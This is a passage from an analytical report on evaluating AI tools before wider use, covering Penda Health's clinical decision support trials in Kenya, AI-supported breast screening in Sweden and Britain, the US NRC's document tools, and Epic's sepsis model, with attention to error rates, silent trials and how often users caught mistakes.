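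If 7.8 per cent of the audited responses had also been harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, though the mix of cases may also have changed. For major concerns, the chance of finding none was about 8 per cent, so the audit could easily have missed them. The panel's figure for major concerns may be too high, because one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 and many were judgement calls. Even so, an audit of 100 cases by an organisation's own staff is a weak basis for expanding the use of a tool whose mistakes could be fatal.

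The larger review also came too late to influence the next stage. Penda advertised for the reviewers on 30 January 2025, the day it began rolling out the second version.

### How often clinicians caught harmful advice

The 2024 cases are unusual because the reviewers could see the clinician's notes before and after the advice:

| What the clinician did with harmful advice | Cases |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 25 |
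| Followed it partly | 42 |
| Did not act on it | 48 |

Clinicians kept 42 per cent of the harmful advice out of their final notes. In 547 cases the original notes raised a safety concern, and the tool helped to remove or reduce the danger in only 118 (22 per cent). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than helpful advice.

This comparison may overstate how easily the tool misled clinicians. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as when the tool endorsed a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by leaving their notes alone, but they usually had to change them to follow helpful advice. They made no changes in response to the tool in 62 per cent of all cases, so inertia could explain much of the difference.

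Harmful advice remained in the final notes of 67 of the 1,469 patients, or 4.6 per cent. Follow-up found that none of the 67 came to harm, but by the rule of three (3 divided by 67), that is still compatible with harm to as many as about one in 22 such patients.

### Green, yellow and red alerts

Clinicians used the first version in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda therefore redesigned the tool to check every visit automatically and show one of three signals:

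| Signal | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Choose whether to open the advice |
| Red pop-up | A safety-critical problem | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

Many of the design problems concerned the timing and number of alerts. Penda first intended to check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The tool now runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about missing medical history, so Penda raised the threshold for those but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature.

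From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran the tool silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

During the first month, the last alert was still red in 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both the silent group and the group with the tool, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly acting on them. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the tool slowed down as more people used it at once, a fault that had not appeared in tests before the rollout. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and colleagues coached clinicians to use the alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent in the silent group.

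Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, by these proportions:

| Type of error | First month | 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the medical history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (not significant) | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (not significant) | 13% fewer |

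The same software had a much larger effect on diagnosis and treatment once it was fast and clinicians had coaching. A hospital that buys the software without that support should not expect the larger effect.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the improvement may be inflated because the error rate was unusually high and the method of measuring errors was not standard. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that clinicians without it made such errors in about 57 per cent of visits. Two physicians rating the same note agreed on whether it contained an error only slightly to moderately more often than chance would predict. The physicians could judge only what clinicians had written, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so some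 of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. OpenAI, which supplies the model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

### Two deaths and a misleading incentive

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, and reviewers judged that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. In six cases, including two in which the patient died, the tool's alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm if clinicians had seen and followed them.

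One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the silent group. The tool produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels whose clinician had access to the tool. The tool recommended oxygen, but alerts were not yet reliably visible in that first month, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendation.

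As the first death shows, hiding a tool's output during a silent run protects patients from its mistakes but also withholds correct warnings. Withholding warnings is defensible while nobody knows whether they are any good, but it becomes harder to defend the longer the silent period continues. An organisation that plans a silent run should therefore decide beforehand how many cases it needs and stop when it has them.

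Penda's main measure of progress, the share of visits left in red, penalizes clinicians who correctly reject a bad red alert, and managers showed clinicians how they ranked on it. In a later sample of 1,000 red alerts, reviewers judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so a perfect score could require clinicians to act on a bad alert about once in every 24 red alerts. Penda could avoid this by excluding justified rejections from the ranking, or by also crediting clinicians for catching planted errors.

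Clinicians showed signs of learning from the tool. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with access, and hardly changed among the others. This is the opposite of the skill loss reported in Polish colonoscopy, but these clinicians were working with the tool switched on. They may have become better at medicine, or only at writing notes that avoid red alerts.

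### Penda's randomised trial

A separate trial began four days after the rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

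| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures. This is easy to misread because slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If failures are more common at some clinics, the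 raw totals can make the tool look better or worse than it is.

The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told reporters that detecting a modest improvement would take about 139,000 people. The trial used no extra incentives to make clinicians follow the advice, so it may have tested a weaker deployment than the one in March and April.

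As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when clinicians had the tool. They rated 92 per cent of the 1,000 sampled red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20 per cent of the alerts fully and 57 per cent partly. The reviewers judged 72 per cent of the decisions about whether to follow an alert to be unjustified, which looks mainly like under-reliance, since most of the advice was good. Only 42 of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, which is too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians catch bad ones.

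No serious event among the 4,693 patients appeared to result from the tool, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 serious events, so Agweyu and colleagues are right to say that the trial cannot rule out rare harms.

Mateen, who is also the chief AI officer of PATH, the non-profit organisation that sponsored the trial, is now working to introduce the tool in other countries. The case for doing so is that the tool costs 4 cents per patient, improves the notes and has shown no sign of causing serious harm. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient. But its benefit to patients' health has been predicted and not yet measured, and a benefit grade should reflect that. Clinics elsewhere would also need their own silent run, because Penda wrote the tool's instructions around Kenyan guidelines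 and the tests its clinics can do. A new model would need a silent run too. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now old, and Penda designed the tool so that the model would be easy to replace.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial also involved a high-consequence task, since a missed breast cancer can be fatal. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, AI estimated whether each scan needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every scan.

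The researchers reported the results in three steps, which *Augmentation or erosion?* sets out in order:

| Analysis | Measure | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 80,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| All 106,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| All women, after follow-up | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All women, after follow-up | Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

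An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The number of interval cancers is the best available measure of what screening missed, but counting them takes about two years. The first analysis therefore checked safety with a faster measure, the number of cancers found at screening. The researchers had decided beforehand that screening had to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, and it easily did. The number of readings fell by 44 per cent.

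Setting a limit in advance was good practice, but this limit was too lenient to offer much protection. Radiologists without AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, so the AI group could have found 40 per cent fewer and still met the limit. The comparison with the control group was much better evidence of safety.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to the final results. They would accept AI-supported screening as no worse only if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but the reduction could be due to chance. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms.

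The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. For every 10,000 women, the AI group had about 14 more cancers found at screening but only two fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 12 might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could be harder, and some might never have caused illness. Finding a harmless cancer is a harm because it may lead to unnecessary surgery. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

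The early results did predict the later ones here. Detection stayed higher with AI, and the feared rise in interval cancers did not occur. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to implement AI-supported screening.

That expansion means many scans no longer get a second reader who could catch a mistake. If a new scanner or a software update made the AI rate high-risk scans as low-risk, a single radiologist would have to notice. Regions that adopt the system should therefore keep sending a random sample of low-risk scans to two readers and compare their findings. The trial compared whole screening methods, so its main results do not show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors.

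### What silent trials have found

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a British test of a different mammography system, made by Google, and shows why screening services need to keep checking such systems. The researchers first ran the software on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. It flagged 54.1 per cent of the cancers that emerged over 39 months, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. These figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the longer follow-up picked up more of the missed cancers.

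The software then ran at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the researchers had to recalibrate the software's threshold for flagging a scan. If the sites had used the original threshold for real decisions, the balance between missed cancers and false alarms would have differed from the one the researchers had tested.

The Canadian kidney model described earlier failed its first silent trial for a similar reason. Penda's silent group showed that clinicians were ignoring alerts, and the fault caused by heavy use appeared only in live care. In all three cases, the software had passed tests on past cases or other checks, and live use revealed a problem the developers could fix.

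Published silent trials probably overstate the share of tools that go on to clinical use, because a developer has little reason to publish the result when a model fails and is never fixed. To get a reliable figure, researchers would have to register each silent trial before it starts and record what happens to the tool afterwards. Registration would also make it harder for a developer to change the pass mark after seeing the results.

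### Document tools in nuclear power

Nuclear organisations have mostly started with software that finds or sorts text. In November 2024 the Californian utility PG&E announced that its Diablo Canyon plant would use a generative AI tool from the company Atomic Canyon to search technical documents. Search is a sensible first use because an engineer can open the document and check what it says. But a document missing from the results is much harder to notice, as the earlier example of the plant records showed.

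The US regulator is a user of AI as well as a judge of it. The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, last updated in January 2026, lists four uses:

| Tool | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| SimplifAI | Finding and generating text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work | Deployed |
| Microsoft Copilot | Routine administration and communication | Deployed |
| USAi | Secure access to several language models for research and analysis | Pre-deployment |
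| ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government | Testing leading models, including for drafting and summarising non-sensitive information | Pre-deployment |

SimplifAI already supports licensing, where an overlooked requirement could affect the safety of a reactor, while the NRC is still testing other models on non-sensitive documents. The order of these stages therefore does not match how serious a mistake would be, possibly because it reflects security approval and purchasing as much as risk. The NRC says AI does not replace professional judgement, so the risk depends heavily on how well its staff check the output.

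The NRC also hopes that SimplifAI will preserve knowledge as experienced staff leave. That would be a benefit, but those staff will no longer be there to notice when a search misses a relevant safety analysis. The agency's inventory describes expected benefits but gives no error rates, catch rates or criteria for moving a tool to the next stage.

Some developers are moving from finding text to drafting it. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would work with Microsoft on AI that assembles the engineering and safety reports needed for nuclear licences, for people to refine. SimplifAI's ability to generate text is a similar step beyond search. Drafting deserves a higher consequence grade than search when the document supports a safety decision, because the draft may leave out a hazard. Success at search is little evidence that a tool is ready to draft safety documents, because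 finding the right page doesn't show that it can produce a complete document.

A fair test would give the tool uncorrected versions of old applications in which reviewers had found serious gaps, then measure how often engineers working from its drafts found those gaps. Until a developer or regulator publishes such a test, any time saved on drafting should count as a financial benefit, not a safety one.

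### A sepsis model that skipped the stages

By contrast, hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers had published a large test of it. Epic is a large US supplier of electronic medical records, and its model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. It scored 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays, and about one alert in eight was correct. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

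Hospitals could easily overlook this failure because doctors often recognised the sepsis when the model missed it, so nobody had reason to record a software error. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites the case as an example of a decline in performance that routine use did not reveal.

A short silent run would probably have revealed that the model missed most sepsis cases. About 7 per cent of the Michigan stays involved sepsis, so 1,000 stays would include roughly 66 cases, of which the model would have missed about 44. A large hospital could collect 1,000 stays within weeks.

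Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training helps when patients or records differ between hospitals, but it does not address the original model's apparent reliance on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as their orders for tests. Researchers at Michigan reported in 2024 that the original model did about as well as guessing once they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Hospitals testing a sepsis model should therefore measure how many patients it identifies before the staff do, because a later alert has almost no benefit.

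### Comparing the deployments

The deployments differ most in what the organisations decided beforehand and what they measured about their users:

| Deployment | Criteria fixed beforehand | Measured how often users caught errors? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's first version | None reported for the audit | Yes, but after the next version was in use | Penda redesigned and expanded it |
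| Penda's randomised trial | Main outcome and sample size, but no rule for stopping early because of benefit | Partly, for a sample of red alerts | Researchers plan wider use |
| Swedish screening | Minimum detection rate and a limit on extra interval cancers | Not in the main results | Many regions are adopting it |
| NRC document tools | None published in the inventory | None published in the inventory | Two are in use and two in preparation |
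| Epic's original sepsis model | None public before its wide adoption | Not in the 2021 validation | Epic revised it |

Early results were a good guide to later results on the same measure, but a poor guide to other outcomes. In Sweden, detection was higher among the first 80,000 women and remained higher in the full trial. In Kenya, notes improved in both the rollout and the trial. However, fewer errors in Penda's notes did not lead to a detectable fall in treatment failures, and a clean internal audit did not mean that the advice was harmless.

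A mistake could be fatal from the first day in all of the medical cases, so none of them tests the main claim for starting in low-consequence work. Penda and the Swedish researchers reduced the risk by keeping a clinician in charge and comparing results with a control group. Nuclear document search is closer to a low-consequence start, but its users have not published enough to show whether success there predicts success in safety work. The case for starting in low-consequence work therefore still rests mainly on the reasoning about limited harm.

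In Penda's trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or ending the trial. Such a board can protect patients even when nobody knows which early measures predict results at the next stage, provided that it sees harms quickly. It would have been much less useful against the main risk in the Swedish screening trial, interval cancers, because these took two years to appear and by then all the women had been screened.
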